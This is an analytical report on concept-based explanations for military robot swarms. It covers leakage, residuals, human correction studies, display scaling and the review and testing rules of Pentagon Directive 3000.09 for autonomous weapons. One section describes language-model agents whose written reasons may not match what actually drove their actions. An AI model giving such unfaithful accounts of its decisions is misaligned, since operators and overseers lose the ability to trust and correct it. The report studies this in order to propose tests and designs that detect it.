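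Leakage is information hidden in a concept value beyond what the concept's name describes. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on handwritten digits to estimate two concepts, whether a digit was a four and whether it was a five. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer to both was always no. Another network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two estimates. Without leakage it would have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time because the estimates varied with the shape of the digit.

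The concept network had trained without any information about the odd-or-even task, so leakage can arise even when nothing in training rewards it. Whitening, which Zabounidis and colleagues used to separate the residual from the concepts, did not prevent leakage in another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments. The whitened concepts were uncorrelated, but the researchers could still predict each concept from the parts of the network assigned to the others.

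Ordinary tests often miss leakage because it does not always reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it classify people as male.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a way to measure it. For each concept *i*, their main score is

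leakage*ᵢ* = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *ĉ*ᵢ is the predicted value, *c*ᵢ the true value and *y* the correct answer to the task. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer, and dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the digit experiment *I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*) is zero because the true value is always "no", so any information the predicted value carries about whether a digit is odd counts as leakage. A companion score measures how much more information the predicted concept values carry about one another than the true values do.

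Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classify pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both had perfect scores, to three decimal places, on the concepts and on the final answers. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which changed only the decimals of those values. The first model remained as accurate as the true concepts allowed, but the second fell 67 percentage points short of that. The second model, the leaky one, had been trained with a penalty for wrong concepts one-tenth as large as the first's. Raising the penalty reduces leakage, but raising it too far makes the model learn its task badly.

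A low leakage score can also mislead. Three of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.0017. The fourth predicts its answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts did not need to carry hidden information. Scores also depend on how researchers estimate them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of estimator affected the stability of their own measure, which they tested mainly on synthetic data.

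The simplest remedy is to train the two parts of the network separately and round every concept to yes or no before the policy uses it. In the mist example, 0.91 and 0.97 would both become 1. Parisini and colleagues found that models built this way had leakage scores not significantly different from zero. However, Mahinpei and colleagues caution that even a modest number of yes-or-no concepts can carry more information together than one would expect. Rounding is also impractical for some robot concepts, such as the angle to an opponent.

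The "hard" control policy in the tag experiment had no residual, but it still passed on probabilities, angles and distances, so leakage was possible. It does not seem to have needed leaked information to win, because it won about as many simulated games when the oracle replaced its predictions with true values.

### Missing concepts and the price of a residual

Engineers can't give an operator a concept they didn't think of. If the search drones have no concept for flooded roads, the operator can't see whether the drones have recognised the water, and has no concept value to change if they haven't.

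The missing information may still affect the robots' behaviour. Parisini and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. In training, the model may learn to store clues about spread in the values for the tumour's appearance. A doctor who corrected the grade could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

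Mahinpei and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They made up a task whose answer depended on three independent concepts, then gave the model labels for only two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network that received the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. The model scored 0.999 because its values for those two concepts also contained information about the third.

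A residual gives such information a separate channel. Espinosa Zarlenga makes the best argument for one. He thinks researchers have been too quick to treat all leakage as harmful. He tested models that identify bird species from 22 named concepts, instead of the 112 that researchers commonly use with the same photographs. A model limited to these concepts was right 47.6 percent of the time, while a model with 500 extra unnamed values was right 73.3 percent of the time and predicted the named concepts almost equally well. He argues that if people can rarely list every concept that matters, the alternative to a residual is a model too inaccurate to use.

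He also shows how to keep such a model correctable, by adding a penalty to its training:

*L*ᵢₙₜ = average task error when every named concept has its true value

This penalises the model for any mistake it makes when it has the true concepts. The network can most easily avoid the penalty by using the named values for what they record and the residual for everything else. Several designs that had barely improved under correction did improve after training with this penalty. The bird model with 500 unnamed values also came to use its concepts much as the model with no unnamed values did. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs that counted most towards each species, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

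This weakens the case against residuals. The soft control policy in the tag experiment was trained without such a penalty, so its failure under correction doesn't prove that every residual will prevent an operator's corrections from working. But the bird model chose one answer for each photograph, while a drone acts repeatedly and its movements change what it observes next. The 500 values also remain unreadable. If an error in the residual makes a drone treat floodwater as a road, the operator can only override the drone's behaviour, as with an ordinary neural network.

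### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage may severely reduce the effect of corrections under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. Operators are especially likely to need corrections then.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) had studied the problem a year earlier in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They added random specks to photographs of birds and other animals, then corrected the concepts one group at a time. Models without a bypass eventually reached the same accuracy on speckled photographs as on clean ones, because the corrections replaced everything the specks had damaged. Models with a residual or a similar bypass often stayed well below their accuracy on clean photographs, even after every concept had been corrected, because the specks had also distorted the unnamed information, which the corrections did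 not change. The researchers call this "leakage poisoning". It matches the explanation that Zabounidis and colleagues gave for the soft control policy's failure on real robots.

Their remedy, a design called MixCEM, reduces the unnamed information when the model is unsure. It represents each concept as

fixed part + (1 − *H*(*p*)) × part that depends on the image

where *p* is the predicted probability of the concept and *H*(*p*) is its uncertainty, from 0 to 1. At a probability of 0.5, uncertainty is at its maximum and the image-dependent part disappears. At 0.9, about 53 percent of it remains, and at 0.99 about 92 percent.

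After concept corrections, MixCEM improved on an earlier design by up to about 48 percent on corrupted photographs, but it was not robust without corrections. In one bird test with too few concepts, specks in 5 percent of the pixels cut its accuracy from about 75 percent to 30 percent, while the earlier design's accuracy was 24 percent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add that corrections may not restore full accuracy when concepts are missing, and that nobody can correct a concept when the image is too damaged to judge.

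The method depends on the model being less certain when conditions are strange. On average, the model was less certain about the speckled photographs. In the valley, however, the images could be clear, and the drones might give "moving west" a probability of 0.99. MixCEM would then keep nearly all of the misleading information.

### What people do when they can correct a model

In the largest relevant experiment, people changed only a minority of the wrong concept values. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, recruited 705 people for two studies. Participants in one study classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and those in the other identified which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model's answer was wrong on two. Some participants received no help, some saw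 only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change the concepts and watch the answer update.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong concept values that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a value | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
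| Accuracy with concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

People were much better at telling wrong values from right ones for the sparrow concepts, which were visible (such as a striped chest), than for the email concepts, which were matters of opinion (such as whether a message created time pressure). On sparrows, they were right 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one value and 79 percent when they changed none. On emails, changing values made no significant difference. This favours concepts like "foot team moving west", which a person can check against a camera image, over concepts like "hostile intent".

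The low rate of wrong changes is less reassuring than it looks, because most concept values are normally right. Suppose a display contains 100 yes-or-no values, ten of them wrong. People who behaved like the sparrow participants would fix about three of the ten and spoil four or five of the other 90. If a share *p* of the values is wrong, the changes improve the display only when

0.33 × *p* > 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

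which requires more than about 13 percent of the values to be wrong. At the email rates, the threshold is about 29 percent. Some participants probably changed values just to see what would happen, and none were trained operators, so these thresholds are rough. They suggest that an operator should leave a reliable display alone unless there is outside evidence of an error. In the tag experiment, unprompted human corrections would be more likely to help on the real robots, whose concept values were often wrong, than in simulation.

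Expertise does not remove the problem. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten skin images with a model's help. Seven changed concept values, 93 times in all, and their accuracy was 78.6 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for the five who changed none. With so few people, the study could have missed a real benefit.

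In the same paper, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could change the model's concepts, 23 did. They agreed with the model more often after making changes but did not play significantly better, and Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts can lead people to trust a model too much. More encouragingly, people made fewer changes to an accurate model's concepts as the session went on, but kept changing about two per move when the concepts were wrong.

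The changes often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's final answer. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the concepts people choose to correct and those the model relies on. An operator facing this problem would get through four of the five steps but fail at the last, when the swarm doesn't respond as intended.

Correcting concepts to their true values can still turn right answers into wrong ones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an automated test on bird photographs in which corrections raised accuracy from 76.5 to 83.2 percent. They fixed 61 percent of the wrong answers but spoiled 10 percent of the right ones, or roughly one spoiled for every two fixed. False corrections do more harm. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a test that used deliberately wrong values to imitate a fallible expert, and even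 slight errors caused a marked further loss of accuracy.

The strongest objection to these results is that participants had only the item on the screen as evidence, while an operator may also have a phone call from the foot team. Better evidence should raise the share of good corrections, but nobody has yet measured by how much with a moving team of robots.

### From 26 values to 50,300

Each defender in the tag game had its own set of concept values. The published counts per defender, 13, 18 and 28 for teams of two, three and five, fit the formula 5*n* + 3, where *n* is the number of robots on each side. Multiplying by *n* gives the team's total.

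| Robots in the team | Values per robot | Values for the team at each time step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 13 | 26 |
| 3 | 18 | 54 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 |
| 100 (extrapolated) | 503 | 50,300 |

Zabounidis and colleagues tested no team larger than five, so the last row is an extrapolation from their counts. It also assumes 100 opponents. With five opponents instead, 100 robots would have 28 values each, or 2,800 in total.

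The numbers are outputs of the network, and several outputs can describe one fact. For example, the attackers' strategy has three outputs, for left, right and random. By the paper's definitions, each robot in a swarm of *n* has 3*n* + 2 separate facts, which makes 30,200 for a hundred robots. At one fact per second, an operator would need more than eight hours to read a single time step. Furby and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts, but even three robots have 54 values between them.

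Using concepts for the whole team would shrink the display. The six search drones need only one entry for the foot team's direction, and the operator can correct it for all of them at once. The display should still show how many drones hold each value, since "west: 5, east: 1" might mean that one drone has seen the bridge. The drones can also agree and be wrong, as in the valley, where the display would read "west: 6". Some concepts are hard to merge, such as angles and distances, which differ for every pair of robots. The oracle's most useful corrections in the tag game were to these concepts.

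Another approach is to show only the values the model is unsure about. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) sorts concepts by uncertainty so that an expert checks the most doubtful ones first, which saves effort when the expert's time is expensive. With 50,300 values, an alert on the most uncertain 1 percent would still list 503, and it would leave out any mistakes the model made with confidence.

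Engineers could instead list the concepts that most affect the robots' actions. This would direct attention to errors that matter, but a false correction to an influential concept also does the most harm. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested two ways of choosing which concepts to correct, by uncertainty and by influence, on models trained on badly labelled data. With 40 percent of the labels wrong, neither method made up for the poor training, and neither did correcting every concept.

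Software can also reuse corrections. The system in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) keeps a memory of known mistakes and compares new inputs with them. It can then warn of a likely error or apply the earlier correction automatically. In a swarm, an operator could correct one drone and the software could offer the same correction for any drone with similar images. This would save a great deal of work, but it would spread a wrong correction just as easily.

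The most workable display probably combines these methods. It would show a handful of team concepts, a count of the drones whose estimates differ and, on request, details of individual drones. It would no longer show all of the swarm's estimates, so the designers' choice of what to display would determine which errors an operator could find. Testers would need to plant errors in the omitted information.

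### When every robot is right and the group is wrong

Suppose all six search drones correctly register that their batteries are low and the landing pad is free. They all fly to the pad and arrive at the same time. Every concept value on the operator's screen was true when the drones made their choices, but the fault lies in the combination of their actions, which no single robot's concepts cover.

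The defenders in the tag experiment had a milder version of this problem when both pursued the same opponent, though either might have been right to pursue it alone. Coverage of the valley is also a property of the group. A drone's data can include its exact position without showing that the west side is empty.

Adding group concepts, such as "west side unsearched" or "two drones heading for one pad", would help, but some part of the system has to compute them from every robot's data, which requires a working link. Engineers also have to foresee a pattern before they can name it, whereas the Pentagon's directive calls for testers to look for *unanticipated* emergent behaviour.

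Researchers can use concepts to find some patterns that nobody named. Grupen overwrote the concepts of two agents playing capture the flag, measured the effect on each, and identified their roles, although neither role was a concept. One agent depended on information about the opposing attacker and its own flag, so he identified it as a defender. The other depended on information about both opponents and both flags, so he identified it as the attacker. Such tests provide useful evidence about a swarm before fielding, but an operator could not overwrite a flying swarm's concepts just to learn how its members depend on each other.

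### True values and lawful attacks

In the tag game, the concept Range records only whether a tag would work. An armed drone could have a similar concept, "enemy soldier within range", and its value could be accurate even if the soldier was surrendering.

The law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison depends on the attack's purpose and the commander's alternatives, as well as on what is in front of the drone. The concept "tank" would have the value "true" whether the tank stood in an empty field or beside a hospital.

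Engineers could add concepts for relevant facts, such as "civilians within 50 metres" or "hands raised". These would give an operator better grounds for a decision and a way to correct a dangerous mistake. A concept called "lawful target" would be much worse, because it would present a legal judgment, made by whoever labelled the training data, as if it were another observation. An operator who saw "lawful target" marked "yes" would have little to check that judgment against.

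### When a language model gives the reason

DARPA's DICE program plans to build agents on large language models, which can describe their reasons in fluent sentences. An agent might report, "I am searching the east because the foot team is going west." This is easier to read than a table of concepts, but the design of a language model does not guarantee that the stated reason caused the action.

If the agent writes the reason after choosing the action, the reason can't have caused the choice. The model produces a likely explanation for what it did, just as it produces any other text. It might give the same explanation even if it had really gone east because an earlier message mentioned east first.

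Writing the reasoning before the action is better, because the model can then use that reasoning when it chooses. But the model also still has the original images and messages, which act like a residual because they can affect the choice without passing through the written reasoning. If the operator changes "west" to "east" in the text, the model may still respond to the images that misled it.

Researchers have made a similar mistake about other parts of neural networks. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that people often treat attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each part of its input, as the causes of the model's predictions. There is strong evidence that these weights do not reliably reflect how the model decides.

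Testers can check a written reason as they would a concept, by changing the stated fact, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the action changes accordingly. They can also change something the agent did not mention, such as the order of its messages. If the action changes but the stated reason doesn't, the explanation is at least incomplete.

A more reliable design would have the language model fill in a short form, with entries such as "foot team direction: west", and a separate program choose the movement from the form alone. This would guarantee that the stated reason caused the movement, and the operator could edit that reason. The form would need fixed choices because free text, like a leaky concept, could pass information to the program without the operator noticing.

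Another possibility is to adjust the language model's internal activity. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to steer the model. Espinosa Zarlenga compares this to correcting a concept, because both depend on finding where the network stores the idea. A swarm operator would still need to know that a pattern labelled "west" stands for the foot team's direction, not every mention of the west.

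### Policy demands and what concepts supply

The assessments below assume that the control policy has no residual. A residual makes the operator's understanding less complete and corrections less reliable. Most of the requirements come from Directive 3000.09, but the one for corrective action comes from the presidential memorandum of June 2026.

| Policy demand | Verdict | What concept explanations supply |
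| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent feedback on system status | Met for small teams, if "status" includes beliefs | The current value of every named concept |
| An interface that trained operators readily understand | Partly met | Plain names for beliefs, but too many values for a large swarm |
| Technology that relevant personnel can explain and audit | Partly met | A record of the values behind each action, without any leaked information |
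| Operators who understand the system's capabilities and limits | Partly met | Error rates for each concept, which instructors can teach, but no readable rule from concepts to actions |
| Corrective action as needed | Partly met | A direct way to change a false belief, which has worked with an oracle but not yet with a human swarm operator |
| Analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour | Partly met | A way to study in simulation how robots depend on one another, but no warning during a mission |
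| Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Partly met | Some of the facts on which a judgment depends |
| Use of force that complies with the law of war | Not addressed | True values do not establish that an attack is lawful |
| Ending an engagement or asking for input when outside the set limits | Not addressed | A false belief may keep the swarm from detecting that it is outside them |
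| Clear procedures for deactivating functions | Not addressed | The swarm needs a separate stop control |

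## What a reviewer must verify before and after fielding

Concept corrections have worked when supplied by an oracle but not yet when supplied by a human swarm operator, so a reviewer cannot approve a swarm just because it uses the technique. The reviewer needs evidence about the particular swarm, its operators and the conditions they will face.

Reviewers can demand that evidence during the reviews required by Directive 3000.09. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Paragraphs 4.1.c and 4.1.d of the January 2023 text, which AGORA reproduces, list what they must verify. The lists do not specify how much evidence is enough, and many swarms can be exempt from review.

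### Deciding whether a swarm needs the senior review

An autonomous weapon needs the review unless its intended use falls under an exemption. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel targets (equipment, not people).
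3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming it.

An exempt swarm skips only the senior review. It still needs an understandable interface, realistic testing and a legal review.

The first exemption matters most for swarms. Suppose a company delivers twelve armed drones that can recognise any tank of a certain model. If the drones have an order for attacking a formation the operator has selected, but none for hunting tanks of that model, they count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Adding the hunting order would make them autonomous, though it might take only one line in a settings file. Paragraph 2.12.c forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval, but a unit under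 attack may not realise that changing a setting has changed the weapon's classification.

The directive tells the Pentagon's acquisition chief to make programs document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A reviewer should read that document, then check it against the drones' behaviour. After an operator selects six tanks, testers could hide one and park a seventh of the same model 300 metres away. If a drone attacks the seventh tank, it has chosen a target nobody selected. The company could call this a malfunction, because the exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to do, but it would then have to explain how it will prevent the malfunction.

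Drones that propose targets and wait for approval also count as semi-autonomous. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the researcher Anna Mysyshyn telling a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A record of a thousand approvals is weak evidence of judgment. A reviewer would learn more from a test in which testers plant wrong proposals and count how many the operators reject.

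The third exemption is new in the 2023 text and could be very broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that its scope depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. Breaking Defense notes that enemy tanks tend to have people inside, which makes the limit to materiel targets less clear. A reviewer could ask whether the swarm's orders let it approach the enemy and then attack on the grounds that it is defending itself.

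The 2023 text also extended the second exemption to weapons located away from the installation they defend. Breaking Defense points out that such a weapon may keep firing if its network fails and the remote operator can no longer see it or give it orders. The exemption requires an operator to supervise the weapon, so a company claiming the exemption should show what the weapon does when the connection fails.

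A swarm can also fall outside the review because of its stage of development. The Pentagon's Michael Horowitz confirmed in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. But fielding means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use, so a unit that took a prototype from the Orchestrator contest on a real armed mission would be fielding it.

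### Before formal development

The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering conduct the first review. There may be little more than a design and some early prototypes at this stage, so most of the evidence is plans. The table pairs each item in paragraph 4.1.c of the directive with evidence about operators, which the directive does not prescribe.

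| What officials must verify | Evidence to request |
| --- | --- |
| The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | A timeline of each decision, with what the operator will see and how long they will have; trials of a mock-up with planted errors |
| The weapon will finish within its limits, or stop or ask | A list of limits that drones can check without the estimate that may be wrong |
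| The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Simulated attacks with lookalike vehicles and a formation that scatters |
| The design minimises failures and resists tampering | A method for telling a genuine correction from a forged one |
| Test plans are adequate for the possible consequences | Planted errors, deadlines, pass marks and the number of trials, all fixed in advance |
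| Plans exist for following the AI ethical principles | The names of the offices that will explain, audit and disengage the system; a specification for its logs |
| Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | The lawyers' assumptions about what an operator can see and stop |

The easiest time to ask for a way to correct the drones' beliefs is before a company trains the control policy, because adding named concepts later means training it again. Logs are also easiest to request then, because they need storage and synchronised clocks on every drone.

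The officials should also set the number of trials now. Once a program has spent its test budget, its managers will be tempted to choose a pass mark that the results already meet.

### Before fielding

For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place as a reviewer. Paragraph 4.1.d requires more than plans. Its first requirement is a demonstration that the system, its interface and its training allow people to exercise judgment.

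| What officials must verify | Evidence to request |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities, interfaces, doctrine and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment and lawful use | Whole interventions completed before the deadline, with false alarms and new harm counted too |
| Safety and cyber protections are in place, with a regime for monitoring changes in conditions, data and use | Attempts to forge or block corrections; thresholds that trigger an investigation, and the name of whoever receives the alert |
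| Tests assess performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Field trials with decoys, jamming and late data |
| Engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour | A timed exercise, from a fault report to a retested update on every drone |
| Operators and commanders have adequate training and use it to understand the system's limits | A test in which ordinary operators predict where the swarm is likely to fail |
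| The interface is understandable, shows system status and has clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions | Timed questions about the display; a stop order sent to every drone in contact |
| Use of the AI will follow the ethical principles | An outside engineer's reconstruction of a decision from the logs |
| Lawyers have completed their review | Confirmation that they reviewed the version and the uses now up for approval |

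The text in the third row requires tests to "assess" reliability under realistic conditions, in proportion to the possible consequences, but it sets no minimum score. Officials could approve the swarm even after an accurate report that operators corrected four errors in ten.

Reviewing officials will mostly rely on reports from the armed service that wants the weapon. They should ask to see records of failed trials as well as summaries, and at least one complete recording of an operator making a mistake.

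### What a concept-based swarm has to add

Suppose the twelve drones use the concept "belongs to the selected formation". Friendly soldiers have captured a tank of the same model and are towing it away from the junction, but the drones assign it to the formation. The operator learns of the capture by radio and changes the concept's value for that tank to "no". The drones should then leave it alone. An interface demonstration can make this correction look easy, so the reviewer needs five further kinds of evidence.

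**Concept accuracy in field conditions.** The company should report errors separately for each concept and each important condition, such as smoke, darkness or a towed vehicle. An average accuracy of 97 percent over ten concepts could include one that is right only 70 percent of the time. The tag robots misread their opponents' strategy far more often on real floors than in simulation. Testers need the true values from an independent source, such as trackers on the test vehicles. They should also count how often the drones were wrong when they reported high confidence.

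Testers should measure how each correction affects the group by changing every concept the operator can change, first on one drone, then on some and then on all twelve. They should include wrong corrections and attempts to undo them. They should also test combinations, since correcting three of the tag robots' five concepts produced no visible benefit. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations of values. Testers can run all of these in simulation, then use field trials with inert weapons for the ones that simulation shows to be dangerous.

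**The size and influence of any residual.** The number of unnamed values in the residual is a poor measure of their influence. Testers should keep the concept values fixed and replace the residual with one recorded in another scene. If the drones' choice of target changes, something the operator cannot read or correct is affecting the use of force. Testers should then correct a concept while leaving the residual unchanged. If the company reports no residual, an engineer should inspect the code for other routes around the concepts, such as a memory that feeds directly into the choice of action. Testers should check separately for leakage through the concept values.

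Reviewers must verify that trials test trained operators under time pressure and with lost links. The participants should be soldiers who have taken the standard course, not people who helped build the system. Testers should plant errors without warning in some missions and none in others, and cut the link before, during and after a correction. They should also run some trials late in a long shift.

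**The logs should allow an engineer to reconstruct each decision.** For each decision, the log should contain the drone's observations, concept values, residual, action and software version. It should also record what the operator's screen displayed, what the operator entered and when each drone received it. To test the log, an engineer who was not at the trial feeds the recorded inputs back into the same software and checks that it chooses the same action.

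Storing concept values takes little space, far less than storing camera images. At four bytes per value and ten time steps a second, the 50,300 values of a hundred-robot swarm would fill about 7 gigabytes an hour, or 72 megabytes per robot. Attack drones pose a harder problem because they destroy their logs when they explode. A drone could transmit its last concept values before impact, which would take about 2 kilobytes, but jamming might block the transmission. The reviewer should know what share of attacks would leave no usable record.

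### How many successful trials are enough

In the tag experiment, two real robots won 19 of 20 episodes with every concept corrected. That is a 95 percent win rate, but with only 20 episodes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75 to 99.9 percent.

The lower end comes from asking how poor the robots could be and still produce such a result by luck. If their true success rate were *p*, they would win at least 19 of 20 with probability

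20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰

This equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.75, which is the lower end of the interval. The upper end is the value of *p* at which the probability of losing at least once is 0.025. Leaving 2.5 percent in each tail makes this a 95 percent interval. The interval for the 5 wins in 20 without correction is about 9 to 49 percent, entirely below this one, so the result is good evidence that correction helped, though poor evidence that a team would succeed 19 times out of 20 in future.

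A requirement usually needs only a lower limit. If a swarm with success rate *p* completes *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is *p*ⁿ. To show at least 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough trials that a swarm at 95 percent would get through them all no more than one time in 20:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that works is 59, or 299 for 99 percent reliability. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials.

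| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Companies also have a reason to want the larger tests. A swarm that is 99 percent reliable has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, but a 76 percent chance of passing a test of 93 trials with one failure allowed. The plan must be fixed beforehand, though, because a company that fails the first test and tries again gets another chance to pass by luck. A swarm that is exactly 95 percent reliable passes the 59-trial test about 5 percent of the time, but would pass at least once in ten attempts 39 percent of the time.

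A trial here means a whole mission with a planted error. If twelve drones respond correctly to one correction, that counts as one success, not twelve, because they run the same software and received the same order.

Trials with the same operator are not fully independent either. Suppose ten operators complete six missions each without a failure, making 60 in all. If the correlation between one operator's results is 0.3, a standard approximation gives

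60 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 24

These missions provide about as much evidence as 24 independent ones, which would show reliability of only about 88 percent. Sixty operators with one mission each would provide much better evidence, though training them would cost more.

The 59 trials also support only one claim. To claim 95 percent reliability in each of clear weather, darkness and jamming, the company needs 59 faultless trials in each condition, or 177 in total. The final OFFSET exercise had 20 shifts in about two and a half weeks. At one trial per shift, 59 trials would take three exercises of that size, and 299 would take 15. Running several short trials per shift would reduce the number of exercises, provided the operators don't learn what to expect.

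### Why repeated simulation does not replace field trials

A computer can run 10,000 simulated missions overnight. If the swarm never failed, the same calculation would give a reliability of at least 99.97 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only in the simulated world. If the simulator didn't include towed tanks, running more missions would not show how the swarm handles them.

In the tag game, the hard control policy's uncorrected win rate fell from 83 percent in simulation to 25 percent on real robots. Another million simulated games would have measured the simulated win rate more precisely but would not have helped the researchers predict the rate on real robots.

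If nothing random changes between simulator runs, 10,000 runs provide no more evidence than one. Varying the wind and the starting positions helps, but every run still depends on the simulator's assumptions about cameras, radios and people.

Simulation is still the best way to look for failures, because it lets testers try dangerous corrections without endangering anyone. Testers could use it to find the 20 most troubling situations and then stage them in the field. They should record the simulator's predictions before each field trial. If it predicts that operators will save nine missions in ten and they save only six in ten, testers should be sceptical of its other predictions too.

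### When the software changes

Approval applies to a particular weapon in a particular use, but the software will probably change within months. Section 3 requires testers to test any changes made after the initial operational tests, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools whenever feasible and look for new operating states, which need their own tests. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the Pentagon's operational test office may require a new test of the whole system.

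If engineers add the concept "under tow" so that the drones will recognise captured tanks, they have to retrain the control policy, which can alter every concept prediction and every response to a correction. A reviewer should therefore treat a changed list of concepts as a new operating state and ask for the full set of correction tests again. Changing a concept's name on the screen calls for a new trial with people, because operators could read "belongs to the formation" and "approved target" very differently.

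Running this many field trials conflicts with the demand for rapid reprogramming. If a unit could run six a day, 59 trials would take ten working days and 299 would take 50, by which time the enemy might have changed its decoys. Testers could run the automated tests first, then a short set of field trials on the behaviour that changed, and release the update for limited use while the remaining trials continue. For example, operators might have to confirm every target individually until those trials are finished. The earlier version should stay available in case the new one is worse.

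A modified weapon needs a new senior review, before development and again before fielding, if it differs so substantially from the approved version that it falls outside the earlier approval. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is expected to face. Moving the twelve drones from open country into a town would probably require a new review, as would adding artillery to their targets. Retraining them on winter images is less clear, and the directive does not define "substantially". Ten updates could each be too small to require a review but substantial together, so reviewers should compare every update with the version that officials approved rather than with the previous version.

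Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody planned to test. If operators succeed 95 percent of the time, as they are supposed to, the chance of three or more failures in the first ten real interventions is only about 1.2 percent, so that many failures would be reason enough to investigate. A fall in the number of corrections is harder to interpret, because the swarm may have improved or its operators may have stopped checking. Planting an occasional false belief during training flights would help distinguish the two.

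### Who can check the evidence

The directive sets up a working group to support the officials. Its members come from the offices responsible for policy, acquisition, research, law, AI and operational testing, and from four parts of the Joint Staff. An armed service can ask the group whether a weapon needs review and what problems to expect. The group is only advisory, and a service that is sure its swarm is semi-autonomous does not have to consult it.

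The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is better placed to check trials independently. The office develops standards for operational testing and approves test plans for major programs and others it has chosen to oversee. A swarm of cheap drones may be too small to qualify as a major program. The testing rules would still apply, but the service buying the swarm might be the only one to examine its test plan.

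In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds. An evaluator with less time can still read a summary, but is less likely to attend a trial, plant errors or notice that an operator helped design the interface.

The organisations gaining responsibility for swarms have more reason to want them approved. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. The Autonomous Warfare Command is still being set up. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes a Senate proposal that would make the head of a new robotics command the main operational test authority for such systems. That commander would know the weapons well but would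 be testing equipment their own command exists to promote. An independent office could at least choose the planted errors and keep them secret until the trial.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need if any of four senior officials asks. The four include the officials who would otherwise conduct the review. The waiver covers the requirements in section 4 and the approval rule in paragraph 1.2.c. As written, it does not remove the duty to allow human judgment, the testing rules in section 3 or the legal review. The text does not set an end date for the waiver or require anyone to publish it. A reviewer who receives a waived swarm should ask which tests it has passed, who will complete the rest and when the waiver ends.

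### What Congress may require

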